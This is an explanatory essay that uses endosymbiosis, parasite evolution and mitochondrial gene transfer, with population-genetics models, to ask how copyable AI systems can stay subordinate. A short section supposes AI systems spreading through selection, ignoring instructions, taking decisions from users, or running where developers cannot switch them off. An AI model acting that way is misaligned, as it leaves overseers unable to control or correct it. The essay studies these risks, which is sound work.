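# What endosymbiosis and parasite evolution suggest about keeping copyable AI systems subordinate

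## Replicators that live inside others

Almost every cell in the human body contains mitochondria, small structures that turn food into energy the cell can use. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, still carry a little of their own DNA, and have supplied their hosts with energy for more than a billion years. The nucleus of the same cell contains transposons, or jumping genes, which are stretches of DNA that can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. They do so whether or not the organism benefits, and sometimes a new copy lands in a working gene and breaks it.

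Mitochondria and jumping genes both multiply inside something larger and pass their own small differences on to their copies. Yet mitochondria became part of the cell's machinery, while cells work to suppress jumping genes. Biologists have studied for decades why such cases turn out so differently. The question now matters for AI too, because AI systems are easy to copy and people want them to remain useful and under control. What keeps a subordinate replicator useful to its host, what lets it spread in ways that harm the host, and which of those conditions hold for AI systems?

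### The basic terms

A *replicator* is anything that multiplies by being copied, whether by itself or by something else, and whose copies inherit its differences. A strand of RNA in a test tube with the right enzyme is a replicator. The *host* is the larger unit inside which the copying happens. An aphid, for example, is the host of *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in the aphid's cells. A *symbiont* is an organism in lasting close association with a host. Biologists use the word for harmful associations as well as helpful ones, so a tapeworm is a symbiont just as *Buchnera* is. An *endosymbiont* is a symbiont that lives inside the host's body or cells.

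Jumping genes don't fit this vocabulary well because they are part of the organism's own genome. Biologists class them as selfish genetic elements, which are pieces of DNA that spread through a population without helping their carriers, or while harming them. In *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum*, Drew, Stevens and King compare mobile DNA in bacteria to a symbiont because it too can help or harm the cell that carries it.

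Replicators reach new hosts by two routes. In *vertical transmission*, they pass from a host to its offspring, as when an aphid mother passes *Buchnera* to her embryos. In *horizontal transmission*, they pass between hosts that are not parent and offspring. For example, a mite that feeds on one fruit fly and then another can carry *Spiroplasma* bacteria between them.

*Subordination* is a lasting state in which the host controls when and how much a replicator multiplies. Animal cells control their mitochondria this way because the nucleus contains most of the genes needed to build and copy them. *Defection* occurs when a replicator gains copies in a way that harms its host. For example, a mutant mitochondrion defects if it multiplies faster than its neighbours but produces no energy. *Dependence* means that one partner cannot live or reproduce without the other. Aphids depend on *Buchnera*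 for amino acids that plant sap lacks.

None of these words implies a plan. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) complain in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that terms such as "manipulation" and "selfishness" suggest intent, as well as harm to the host that nobody has measured. The same is true of "defection", which here means only that the replicator's numbers go up and the host's go down.

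### What natural selection requires

The standard statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
- Offspring resemble their parents in this respect.

A population evolves when all three conditions hold. Lewontin's conditions require less than people often assume. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on by means other than genes, such as culture. They don't require scarcity either. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. The individuals also don't have to be organisms.

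Lewontin's best evidence for that last point was test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and the variants that copied faster took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. It doubled every 2.0 minutes with the chemical present, compared with every 4.1 minutes for the original. Both doubled every minute without the chemical.

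*Extended genomes* (Hurst, 2017) applies the same conditions to microbes inside animals and plants. Hosts differ in the microbes they carry, and the differences often affect survival or fertility. But the inheritance condition frequently fails. Many animals pick up their gut bacteria from their surroundings, so a host that does well because of its bacteria does not reliably pass them on to its offspring.

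### Selection at two levels

Replicators inside the same host compete with one another, and this within-host selection favours those that copy fastest there. Their hosts compete at the same time, and this between-host selection favours replicators whose hosts leave more offspring.

An invented example shows how selection within hosts can conflict with selection between hosts. Each host starts life with ten symbionts, some slow-copying and some fast-copying. Host A starts with two fast symbionts and host B with eight. During each host's life, the ratio of fast to slow symbionts doubles. Fast symbionts drain their host, so B leaves fewer offspring than A. All offspring inherit their parent's final mixture.

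| | Host A | Host B | Fast variant overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast variant at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Fast variant at the end of the host's life | 33% | 89% | 61% |
| Offspring, if the drain is severe | 10 | 2 | 43% of the next generation's symbionts |
| Offspring, if the drain is mild | 10 | 8 | 58% of the next generation's symbionts |

The fast variant becomes more common within both hosts. If the drain is severe, it still becomes less common in the population as a whole, because most of the next generation descends from the host where it was rare. It spreads through the population when the drain is mild. The break-even point is between four and five offspring for host B.

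But the hosts' position is worse than a single generation suggests. A's offspring start with 33 percent fast symbionts, its grandchildren with 50, and its descendants two generations later with 80, which is where B began. Selection among hosts can restrain the fast variant for long only if hosts keep differing from one another, for instance because a few offspring inherit only slow symbionts. Population genetics deals with how strong each kind of selection must be, and how many symbionts a host can carry before selection within hosts outweighs selection among them.

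Lewontin describes a case in the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle outside the nucleus, known as *red*, multiplies at the expense of its normal counterpart whenever a cell contains both. A fungus left with only the mutant dies. Selection among the particles therefore favours *red*, but selection among the fungi opposes it, and the mixture persists. Lewontin also warned in 1970 that biologists had far more theory about selection at unusual levels than direct observation of it. Experiments have since filled part of that gap.

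How much the two levels conflict depends on their *shared reproductive interest*, the degree to which whatever multiplies the replicator also multiplies the host. Hurst's review shows that this varies greatly with the route of transmission. A bacterium that passes only from mother to offspring loses copies whenever its host fails to breed, so its reproductive success depends closely on hers. The match is still imperfect. Sons cannot pass the bacterium on, and only some of a host's many bacteria enter her eggs, so variants can compete to be among them.

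The bobtail squid has a looser arrangement. It keeps glowing *Vibrio fischeri* bacteria in a light organ, and their light helps hide it from predators. Every day the squid expels about 90 percent of them into the sea, which is how they reach other squid. A squid that lives longer releases more bacteria, so the bacteria benefit from its survival but not directly from its reproduction. In a crowded gut, where strains come and go, even the host's survival matters less, and a microbe's success depends mostly on outcompeting other microbes.

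### From parasitism to mutualism

Biologists classify symbioses by their net effect on each partner. In parasitism the symbiont gains and the host loses, in mutualism both gain, and in commensalism one gains while the other is roughly unaffected. Drew and colleagues treat parasitism and mutualism as ends of a continuum along which a relationship can move. They add that researchers rarely test whether the symbiont benefits, so in some textbook mutualisms the host may be exploiting the symbiont.

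A change in environment can be enough to shift a partnership between helpful and harmful. *Modeling endosymbioses* reviews experiments in which the green algae living inside some single-celled organisms helped or harmed their hosts depending on how bright the light was. Hurst reports that around 40 percent of wild *Drosophila hydei* flies carry the bacterium *Spiroplasma*, and that carriers resist some parasitic wasps. Where there are no wasps, the protection is useless, but the fly still has to feed the bacteria. Supporting inherited bacteria can take considerable energy, and one such bacterium raises the resting metabolism of its ant host by 10 percent.

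Partnerships also shift between exploitation and mutualism as the partners evolve. *Modeling endosymbioses* describes a laboratory culture in which a host and its endosymbiont went from exploitation to mutualism in five years. Comparisons of family trees suggest that shifts toward mutualism are the more common kind. Drew and colleagues conclude that parasites have often given rise to mutualists, but that the reverse appears rare, and that mutualists more often leave their hosts and return to living independently than become parasites.

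One experiment shows that a symbiont can evolve to protect its host without benefiting from the host's survival. King and colleagues let the bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis* evolve inside nematode worms alongside a more dangerous bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. *E. faecalis* evolved to produce more of the toxic oxygen compounds that suppress *S. aureus*, and so came to protect the worms. But as Hurst points out, the experimenters took the bacteria for each new round from dead worms, so keeping a worm alive brought the bacteria no advantage. The worms' protection was a by-product of the competition between the bacteria, and could be expected to last only as long as *E. faecalis* benefited from fighting its rival.

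Placing a partnership on the continuum also requires a measure of harm, and different measures can give different results. Rózsa and Garay (2023), in *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels*, imagine uninfected hosts that live two years and leave four offspring at the end, and infected hosts that live one year and leave two. The infection halves both lifespan and lifetime offspring, and a vet would call it a disease. Yet after four years one host of either kind has sixteen descendants, because the infected hosts breed twice as often. In another of their examples, infected hosts live shorter lives and leave fewer offspring, but their lineage grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, compared with 1.35 for uninfected hosts. These hypothetical cases show that an infection can harm each individual host without harming the host's lineage.

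*Hamiltonella* bacteria protect aphids from parasitic wasps in the laboratory, but Hoffmann and Cooper cite field studies in which the expected effect did not appear.

### Partners that cannot separate

Partners that die when separated may not be mutualists, even if they appear to be. The clearest evidence comes from amoebae. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) recounts how a strain of bacteria infected a laboratory population of free-living amoebae and killed most of them. The bacteria settled permanently in the few survivors, and before the experiment ended, those amoebae could no longer live without them. Repeating the experiment gave the same result. Later work found that the bacteria suppress the amoeba's production of an essential enzyme, so the amoeba needs the bacteria to supply it. Sullivan thinks it unlikely that the infection ever made the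 amoebae fitter.

He suggests a general route to this state. A symbiont that the host cannot get rid of slightly disturbs one of the host's enzymes. Mutations in the host compensate, so the enzyme works properly again, but only when the symbiont is present. The host now needs the symbiont but is no better off than before it arrived. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, describe a reversible version in which losing its partner harms an organism immediately, though it could eventually recover its old fitness alone.

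Some biologists call such dependence addiction. Hammer, for example, compares it to a coffee habit: "I need coffee just to get back to normal." Hoffmann and Cooper accept that the dependence occurs but prefer to call it an evolved dependency, because hosts do not compulsively seek out their symbionts.

How often it occurs in nature is harder to establish. Sullivan suspects that it may be the rule, but he concedes that proof would require knowing how the host functioned before the symbiont arrived. Researchers knew this for the amoebae, but the information is lost for most natural partnerships. Recent mathematical work makes his suspicion at least plausible. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, find that codependent hosts often end up no better off than they were before they began evolving with their symbionts.

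The early history of the mitochondrion, the most famous case, is lost in the same way. Zachar and Boza warn against inferring from its present usefulness that its ancestor was helpful when it first entered the host. The ancestor may have been a parasite or prey. The arrangement has lasted a billion years, which is good evidence that a stable one is possible but poor evidence of how one begins.

### Shared reproductive interest and AI alignment

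Biologists use the word "align" differently from AI developers. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, for example, says that partners in a new symbiosis have yet to evolve the mechanisms that "align their fitness interests". Partners aligned in this sense share reproductive interests, which can in principle be measured by counting descendants. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend. A cell has no intentions, so nothing in its relation to its mitochondria corresponds to AI alignment.

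Many human intentions have little to do with leaving descendants. An AI assistant that helps someone find reliable contraception does what its user wants while lowering that user's reproduction. Conversely, if AI systems were copied mainly when people had children, humans and AI systems would share a reproductive interest, but the systems might still ignore instructions or take decisions away from their users. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) makes the general point that human and AI reproduction can become closely coupled while human autonomy declines.

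Selection also acts on AI systems, even if none of them wants to multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) observes that systems whose behaviour leads to more copying become more common, and that the benefit of alignment to both sides does not explain why selection would favour it. Biology can therefore give evidence about which variants spread under which conditions. Whether those variants also do what people intend depends on who or what determines which systems are copied, and on what grounds.

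Subordination concerns only control over copying, so a company that controls every copy of a model has subordinated it even if the model follows instructions badly. The developer of a model that follows instructions well may still be unable to find or switch off the machines running it.

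## When selection makes a symbiont serve its host

In the invented example of hosts A and B, selection among hosts could hold back a fast-copying symbiont only if the drain on the host was severe enough. Lynch and colleagues worked out a general condition of this kind for partners that can no longer live apart. It depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of hosts in the population |
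| K | Number of symbionts in each host |
| m | Chance that a host takes in one outside symbiont per generation (horizontal transmission) |
| α | How much one more cooperative mutation in its symbionts helps a host against other hosts |
| β | How much the same mutation handicaps a symbiont against others in its host |

### The model

Each symbiont has a fixed number of sites in its genome, and each site carries either a cooperative or a selfish allele (an allele is one of the alternative versions of a piece of DNA). The symbiont's score, s, is its number of cooperative alleles minus half the number of sites. With 100 sites, a symbiont with 60 cooperative alleles scores 10, and one with 40 scores −10. A positive score means that the symbiont provisions its host, and a negative score that it drains it. Hosts have a similar score, h, for how well they extract resources from their symbionts. Fitness,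 meaning relative success in reproducing, then follows two formulas:

host fitness = e^(αs + δh)

symbiont fitness = e^−(βs + εh)

If α is 0.001, each additional cooperative allele in the symbionts gives the host about 0.1 percent more offspring. If β is 0.001, the same allele makes a symbiont copy itself about 0.1 percent more slowly than its neighbours. δ measures how much the host's own trait, h, helps the host, and ε measures its effect on the symbiont. ε drops out of the results because symbionts in the same host all experience the same h, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others.

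In every generation, some symbionts mutate, and some hosts take in a symbiont from outside. Each mutant or newcomer either dies out or replaces all the other symbionts in its host. Hosts then reproduce according to their fitness and pass their symbionts on.

Chance matters at both levels. A host with slightly better symbionts may still die young, and in a small population such accidents can outweigh a small advantage. Geneticists call the effect of these accidents random genetic drift. Selection is more reliable in large populations, so the result depends on the numbers N and K as well as the strengths α and β.

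### Where the balance tips

The tipping point comes from comparing how often a cooperative allele replaces a selfish one with how often the reverse happens.

Inside a host, a new mutant starts as one symbiont among K. If it has an advantage σ over the others, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−2σ)) / (1 − e^(−2σK))

A selfish mutant has σ = β, and a cooperative one has σ = −β. The cooperative mutant's probability of taking over a host is roughly e^(−2βK) times the selfish mutant's. When βK is 1, cooperative mutants take over a host about one-seventh as often as selfish ones.

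Once a mutant has taken over its host, the same formula applies to competition among the N hosts. Here cooperative symbionts have the advantage, α, so the ratio is about e^(2αN).

Horizontal transmission reduces that advantage. A selfish immigrant is more likely to take over a cooperative host than a cooperative immigrant is to take over a selfish one, and the two probabilities differ by about 2β, regardless of K. Since immigrants arrive at rate m, selfish symbionts gain 2mβ per generation by converting hosts, which reduces the net advantage of cooperative hosts from α to α − 2mβ.

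Multiplying the two ratios gives e^x, where

x = 2[Nα − β(2Nm + K)]

Selection favours cooperative alleles when x is positive and selfish ones when it is negative. The tipping point lies at x = 0:

N = β(2Nm + K) / α

Nα measures how reliably selection among hosts overcomes chance, and βK does the same for selection inside one host. The 2Nm term appears because migration makes symbionts in different hosts compete, as if each host held 2Nm more symbionts. N appears on both sides, and solving for it gives N = βK / (α − 2mβ). If α ≤ 2mβ, no number of hosts is enough.

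Mutation rates have dropped out, because replacement in either direction has to wait for a mutation. Only a bias between the two directions remains. If b is the rate of mutations toward cooperation divided by the rate of mutations away from it, the expected long-run share of cooperative alleles is

b·e^x / (1 + b·e^x)

### A worked example

Suppose that α and β are both 0.001, that each host holds 1,000 symbionts, and that mutation has no bias, so b is 1. The formulas then give these shares of cooperative alleles:

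| m | Hosts needed to tip the balance | Share with 500 hosts | Share with 2,000 hosts | Share with 10,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | no number is enough | 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With purely vertical transmission and equal strengths of selection, selection makes a symbiont serve its host only if there are more hosts in the population than symbionts in each host. If the symbiont has 100 sites, a host whose symbionts have a 0.27 share of host-helping alleles has about 2 percent fewer offspring than it would with an even mixture of alleles, and one whose symbionts have a 0.88 share has about 4 percent more.

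Even very little mixing undoes this. When m is 0.5, a host with 1,000 resident symbionts takes in one outsider every two generations. At that rate, adding hosts no longer helps, because each additional host strengthens competition among symbionts across the population as much as competition among hosts. When m is 1, adding hosts makes matters worse.

The outcome also depends heavily on the ratio of α to β. If α were three times as large, 1,000 hosts would be enough even with an immigrant in every host every generation. But if mutations that destroy a cooperative allele are ten times as common as those that create one, the share with 2,000 hosts and no mixing falls from 0.88 to 0.42.

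Hoffmann and Cooper write that vertical transmission favours coevolution toward mutualism, which is a common expectation. In the model, this holds only when the host population is large enough. In smaller populations, selfish alleles prevail even though symbionts never move between hosts.

### Stalemates, crowding and interference

When both partners evolve, the host's ability to extract resources always increases, and it increases further in larger populations. If horizontal transmission is common, the symbionts evolve toward exploitation at the same time. The two changes can cancel out, so that neither side gains even though each has become good at exploiting the other. For example, when α and δ are equal, a host with h = 50 and symbionts with s = −50 has a fitness of exactly 1, the same as when both scores are zero.

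Symbionts may also change the number a host can hold (K), for example by making its cells larger. When K is larger, chance matters less inside the host, so selfish mutants take over more reliably. In an example from Lynch and colleagues, letting the number of symbionts vary sixfold with their genotype changed how far the symbiont trait evolved by up to a factor of two. The direction of the effect is less certain, since a greedy symbiont might also weaken its host and leave room for fewer symbionts. A host that keeps the number small limits its symbionts' ability to evolve exploitation.

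The formula assumes that one mutation spreads or disappears before the next one starts to spread. When mutations are frequent, several spread at once in different lineages. The model's symbionts don't exchange DNA, so two useful mutations in separate lineages cannot combine, and one is lost. In the simulations, this interference made cooperation harder to evolve, and under some plausible conditions symbionts evolved to exploit their hosts where the formula predicted cooperation. The effect grew with the symbionts' mutation rate, their number per host and β.

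Symbionts gain a further advantage when their host outlives them. The model counts mutations and immigrants per host generation, so if the host lives ten times longer while its symbionts mutate and move at the same pace, each host generation contains ten times as many of both.

### Earlier theory

Lynch and colleagues point out that the geneticist Motoo Kimura found the same tipping point in 1983, in a model of selection among groups within one species. In Lynch and colleagues' model, each group is a host and its symbionts, and the host's genome also evolves.

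The biologist Steven Frank had approached the conflict through relatedness. In his model in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites* (1994), each symbiont has a competitiveness z between 0 and 1. Its share of the host's output is z divided by the average z in that host, and the host's total output is 1 minus that average. A symbiont therefore always gains by competing harder than its neighbours, but a host full of hard competitors produces little.

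Let R be the relatedness of symbionts in the same host, meaning the fraction of all variation in z that lies between hosts rather than inside them. The advantage of competing harder inside a host is (1 − z)/z, and it counts with weight 1 − R. The cost to the host's output is 1, and it counts with weight R. The two balance at

z* = 1 − R

If all the symbionts in a host are identical, their relatedness (R) is 1, and a symbiont gains nothing by outcompeting its neighbours. As relatedness falls, the host suffers more harm.

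Frank also calculated R from the number of symbionts that start each host, k, and the fraction of them that come from other hosts, here called q:

R = 1 / [k − (k − 1)(1 − q)²]

Passing on fewer symbionts protects the host. With 1 percent mixing, the host keeps 85 percent of its potential output when there are 10 founding symbionts (z* = 0.15), but only 34 percent when there are 100. Without mixing, the formula gives R = 1 and no harm, but mutation still makes the symbionts in a host differ. In Frank's simulations of purely vertical transmission, harm increased with the mutation rate, the size of each mutation's effect and the number of founders. He suggests that the same logic may explain why animals typically begin life as a single cell.

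In the model of Lynch and colleagues, relatedness is close to 1 because each host holds only one type of symbiont, except during brief takeovers. High relatedness should favor cooperation, but exploitation can still win because chance weakens selection among a limited number of hosts. Frank's formula does not include this effect of host numbers.

Selection among hosts is also weak if all hosts leave about the same number of offspring, for instance because space is limited. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank 2011) gives a formula for this case. At a relatedness of 0.8, competitiveness settles at 0.2, but it settles at 0.71 if the host's output falls only a tenth as steeply as competitiveness rises. In the newer model, a low α likewise means that helpful symbionts make little difference to how well their hosts reproduce.

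Frank discusses a further condition, drawn from Levin and Bull's work on disease. Variants that evolve inside a host affect the parasite's long-term evolution only to the extent that they spread to other hosts. Harmful variants can evolve repeatedly during an infection and kill the host, yet the parasite population can stay fairly mild if those late variants rarely reach another host.

Models disagree about how much mutation matters. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, simulated groups of replicators that split when they grew too large and never exchanged members. Larger groups and higher mutation rates both favoured cheating. In their earlier models of primitive cells, doubling the group size had about the same effect as quadrupling the mutation rate. When cooperation varied by degrees and selection was weak, the mutation rate hardly affected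 the balance between cooperation and cheating, much as in the formula of Lynch and colleagues. When replicators could only cooperate or cheat, the mutation rate mattered more as selection weakened. Predictions about a particular symbiosis therefore depend on how its cooperative trait varies as well as on the number of symbionts.

### Horizontal transmission can itself evolve

Lynch and colleagues treat m as fixed. But Frank's 1994 paper shows that high relatedness, which reduces harm, also favours symbionts that send offspring to other hosts. A symbiont gains nothing by outcompeting identical copies of itself, but its offspring can gain by outcompeting unrelated symbionts in another host. If each host starts with a single symbiont and a fraction c of travelling offspring die, selection favours sending out a fraction 1/(1 + c) of all offspring, which is more than half even when nine in ten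 die on the way. Symbionts with little conflict among them can therefore evolve horizontal transmission, which brings conflict back, unless the traits needed for travel reduce fitness too much or the host prevents it.

Frank (1996), in *Host-symbiont conflict over the mixing of symbiotic lineages*, found that hosts evolve to prevent symbiont lineages from mixing only under particular conditions. Less mixing often benefits the host population as a whole, but a host gene that reduces mixing spreads only if the hosts carrying it are the ones with milder symbionts. Patel and West (2022), in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis*, propose one way for a host to benefit immediately. Many bacteria use up resources making toxins against unrelated strains, so a host that keeps its symbionts closely related avoids the effects of that warfare. In their models, this immediate benefit could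 be enough for hosts to evolve control over which symbionts live together.

In other models, horizontal transmission can strengthen selection for helping the host. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* describes conditions for this effect and finds that more vertical transmission often weakens such selection. This can happen when the traits that help a host also help the symbiont reach new hosts. The model leaves out competition among symbionts inside a host, which causes the problem in the models of Frank and of Lynch and colleagues, and the paper notes that such competition might dampen the effect. The two results are compatible. Moving between hosts can reward a helpful symbiont, but it also brings rivals together, and which effect is stronger depends on the partnership.

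### Limits of the model

The assumption that each host holds one type of symbiont at a time is reasonable when K is small, because chance and selection then remove variants quickly. It is weaker when hosts have very many symbionts or the symbionts mutate fast, because several types can then coexist and compete throughout the host's life.

The model's hosts also cannot reward or punish individual symbionts, and this omission matters a great deal. In *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, Frean and Abraham (2003) simulated hosts that picked up random symbionts from outside in every generation. Hosts that responded to each symbiont separately still evolved to keep them almost fully cooperative.

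The model also assumes that every mutation that helps the host harms the symbiont, with a constant ratio of benefit to harm. It leaves out mutations that help both partners, which would spread without conflict. It also doesn't cover how a partnership begins, or the advantage a host may gain when a symbiont lets it live somewhere new, which Lynch and colleagues acknowledge is the case for many sap-feeding insects.

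They conclude that, across the range of values they explored, the balance usually favours exploitation and a symbiont serves its host only under a narrow mix of conditions. They do not estimate α, β and m for any living pair, so this does not show how common exploitation is among real symbioses. The direction of each effect is better supported than the overall conclusion, because Frank, using models built on different assumptions, also finds that fewer symbionts per host, less mixing and stronger selection among hosts all favour cooperation.

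## How mitochondria and chloroplasts lost their independence

In the model of Lynch and colleagues, hosts cannot act on individual symbionts, but real cells use genes in the nucleus to control their mitochondria and chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Mitochondria descend from a relative of today's alphaproteobacteria, and chloroplasts from a cyanobacterium. Both ancestors could grow and divide on their own.

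The ancestor of mitochondria probably had thousands of genes. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 99 percent of them have since moved to the nucleus or disappeared. Human mitochondria use more than a thousand different proteins, but their own DNA has only 37 genes. Of these, 13 encode proteins, and the rest encode RNA molecules that help make those proteins. Most animals have kept the same 37 genes for over half a billion years (*The Effects of Rapid Mitochondrial Gene Loss on Organellar Proteomes*). Chloroplasts also contain more than a thousand proteins, and their own DNA encodes only a few percent of them (Allen, 2026, *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*).

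Many of the missing genes vanished, often because the host already had genes that did the same job. Others moved into the host's nucleus through a process of several steps called endosymbiotic gene transfer.

### From organelle to nucleus

A transfer begins when a mitochondrion or chloroplast breaks open and spills DNA into the cell. Some fragments reach the nucleus, where the enzymes that repair broken chromosomes can seal in a piece of stray DNA. Many of these insertions do nothing. *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair* (Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues, 2025) reports that such insertions usually make up between 0.1 and 1 percent of a plant's nuclear genome. In the tree *Moringa oleifera*, chloroplast DNA alone accounts for 4.7 percent.

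To work in the nucleus, a transferred gene needs a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches it on. Organelle promoters are mostly unsuited to the nucleus, so the gene has to land beside a suitable one or acquire one when nearby DNA rearranges. In some species, the genetic code also differs between the organelle and the nucleus. For example, one three-letter sequence that stands for an amino acid in human mitochondria means "stop" in the nucleus, so the cell would cut the protein short.

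The cell now makes the protein outside the organelle and has to deliver it. Most proteins bound for mitochondria or chloroplasts begin with a transit peptide, a short stretch that marks their destination. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) describes how receptors on the organelle's surface bind the transit peptide and pass the protein to channels through the outer and inner membranes. An enzyme inside then cuts the peptide off. A relocated gene can acquire a transit peptide sequence from another nuclear gene. It may also already contain one when it moves, since Butenko and colleagues found stretches resembling transit peptides in a few proteins that mitochondria still make themselves.

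All of this requires a way to get proteins into the organelle, and bacteria generally have no system for importing their host's proteins. Their own transport systems insert proteins into membranes or move them out of the cell, and cannot simply run in reverse, so new import machinery had to evolve. Some of its parts come from bacterial proteins, but the main channel through the outer mitochondrial membrane has no known bacterial ancestor.

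Once the protein made from the nuclear copy of a gene reaches the organelle, the cell has two working copies of that gene. Mutation can then destroy the organelle's copy without killing the cell. The loss also saves energy, because a cell maintains many copies of its mitochondrial DNA but usually only one nucleus. The organelle then depends on the nucleus for a protein it used to make itself.

### How often DNA moves

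*Molecular Poltergeists* (Hazkani-Covo, Zeller and Martin, 2010) describes a 1990 experiment in which Thorsness and Fox measured how often DNA escapes from yeast mitochondria into the nucleus. Yeast needs the gene *URA3* to make uracil, a building block of RNA. Thorsness and Fox used cells whose nuclear copy was defective and put a working copy on a small ring of DNA inside the mitochondria. The cells could grow without added uracil only if the ring reached the nucleus. This happened about once in every 50,000 cells per generation. The ring did not have to join a chromosome for the gene to work, so the experiment measured escape into the nucleus but not permanent insertion.

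In 2003, Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis measured how often chloroplast DNA inserts into the nucleus in tobacco. They added a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin to the chloroplast DNA and gave it a promoter that works only in the nucleus. They then fertilised ordinary plants with pollen from these plants. Tobacco seedlings normally inherit their chloroplasts from the mother, so a resistant seedling must have received the gene through the nucleus of a pollen grain. Of about 250,000 seedlings, 16 were resistant, or one in about 16,000.

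Stegemann and colleagues used a similar gene to look for transfers in leaves. They placed pieces of leaf on kanamycin and waited for resistant shoots to grow. After 60 days they had found about one transfer per hundred pieces, or one in about five million cells. The rate is higher in pollen, probably because developing pollen breaks down its chloroplasts, releasing their DNA.

Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues repeated the leaf experiment with about a billion cells, including cells from plants in which they had disabled one of the two main systems for repairing broken chromosomes. Disabling the system increased transfer, even though repair enzymes are what seal stray DNA into a chromosome. Breaks stayed open longer, so stray DNA had more time to get in before the remaining system closed them. In one mutant line, the gene entered the chromosomes of about one in 35 million leaf cells per day, or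 one in 600,000 over 60 days. In a screen of 647,200 seedlings, disabling a repair system raised the rate in pollen 5- to 20-fold.

The gene reached the nucleus about equally often with and without full repair, so insertion, rather than escape, limits gene transfer. Rapid repair therefore suppresses transfer. This benefits the plant, since an insertion can break a working gene or destabilise a chromosome.

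Many insertions also disappear. Sheppard and Timmis (2009), in *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, studied nine tobacco lines whose nuclei had acquired a resistance gene from the chloroplast. At least five of the lines often lost the gene as their cells divided or formed eggs and pollen.

All these rates are much higher than the rate at which genes move to the nucleus and work there, because the test genes could already work in the nucleus. Timmis and a colleague later looked for plants in which a second chloroplast gene, which had moved with the test gene but lacked a nuclear promoter, had begun to work. In two lines it worked at once, because its chloroplast promoter was weakly active in the nucleus. In the others, DNA rearrangements had joined it to the promoter of the resistance gene beside it. They found no case in which it had acquired a promoter from one of the plant's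 own genes.

### Why genes rarely go back

Genes can move from the nucleus into mitochondrial DNA, but biologists have demonstrated this only in corals and plants. A cell with many mitochondria survives when one of them bursts and releases its DNA, whereas a cell whose nucleus burst would probably die. Loose DNA therefore comes mostly from the organelles.

Gene transfer is also easier to repeat than to reverse. After a failed transfer, the organelle still has its copy of the gene, so another transfer can happen even a million years later. Once a transfer has succeeded and the organelle's copy has decayed, a return would require the nuclear gene to enter the organelle and acquire a promoter that works there. Even then, the return would bring little advantage, because the nuclear copy already works.

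### Why some genes stayed

Biologists know of no species that respires with oxygen and has lost its mitochondrial DNA completely, even though genes have been moving one way, from organelles to the nucleus, for more than a billion years.

Some proteins may be too hard to import into mitochondria. Many membrane proteins are hydrophobic, meaning they repel water. If the cell makes one outside the mitochondrion, the protein may go to the wrong membrane or get stuck on the way in. Cox1 and Cob, which almost all mitochondrial genomes still encode, are among the most hydrophobic. Butenko and colleagues report that when researchers moved human mitochondrial genes to the nucleus, the cell misdirected the hydrophobic proteins but not the less hydrophobic Atp8. Yeast can use a relocated *COX2* gene if researchers first make its protein less hydrophobic, although the strains still have defects. *A new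 set of mutations in the second transmembrane helix*, published in 2025, describes further changes that make the relocated gene work substantially better.

Medical researchers are also trying to treat inherited mitochondrial disease by putting copies of mitochondrial genes in the nucleus, but they disagree about how well this works. *Mitochondrial diseases*, a 2025 review, lists five human genes whose proteins enter mitochondria and function there after the genes are relocated. *Adeno-Associated virus-based approaches for mitochondrial diseases*, from 2026, describes solid evidence as limited. In one apparent success with the gene *ND6*, the cells had recovered because some of their own mitochondrial DNA had mutated back to normal. Protein import is clearly an obstacle, but it may not block every protein completely.

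Allen has a different explanation, which he calls co-location for redox regulation. Chloroplasts and mitochondria capture energy by passing electrons along a chain of proteins. If one part of the chain runs too fast or too slow, electrons leak out and form toxic oxygen compounds, so each organelle has to adjust its supply of these proteins to its own needs.

He imagines a cell with 100 chloroplasts and all their genes in the nucleus. One chloroplast runs short of a protein complex called photosystem I and signals for more. The nucleus can increase production but cannot send the proteins only to that chloroplast, so the other 99 receive too much and become unbalanced. If each chloroplast has its own copy of the key genes, it can correct the shortage without disturbing the others.

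Experiments on chloroplasts support part of this account. Chloroplasts isolated from pea plants make different proteins depending on the state of their electron chain, even with no nucleus present. In mustard seedlings, light that drives one part of the chain faster than another turns on chloroplast genes for the slower part. The evidence for mitochondria is weaker because biologists have not found a widely shared mechanism by which the electron chain controls mitochondrial genes.

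Algae with a single chloroplast have also kept their chloroplast genes, and Allen counts this in favour of his hypothesis. But the argument from 100 chloroplasts does not explain why these genes stayed, because proteins cannot go to the wrong chloroplast when there is only one. A need for fast local control might explain it.

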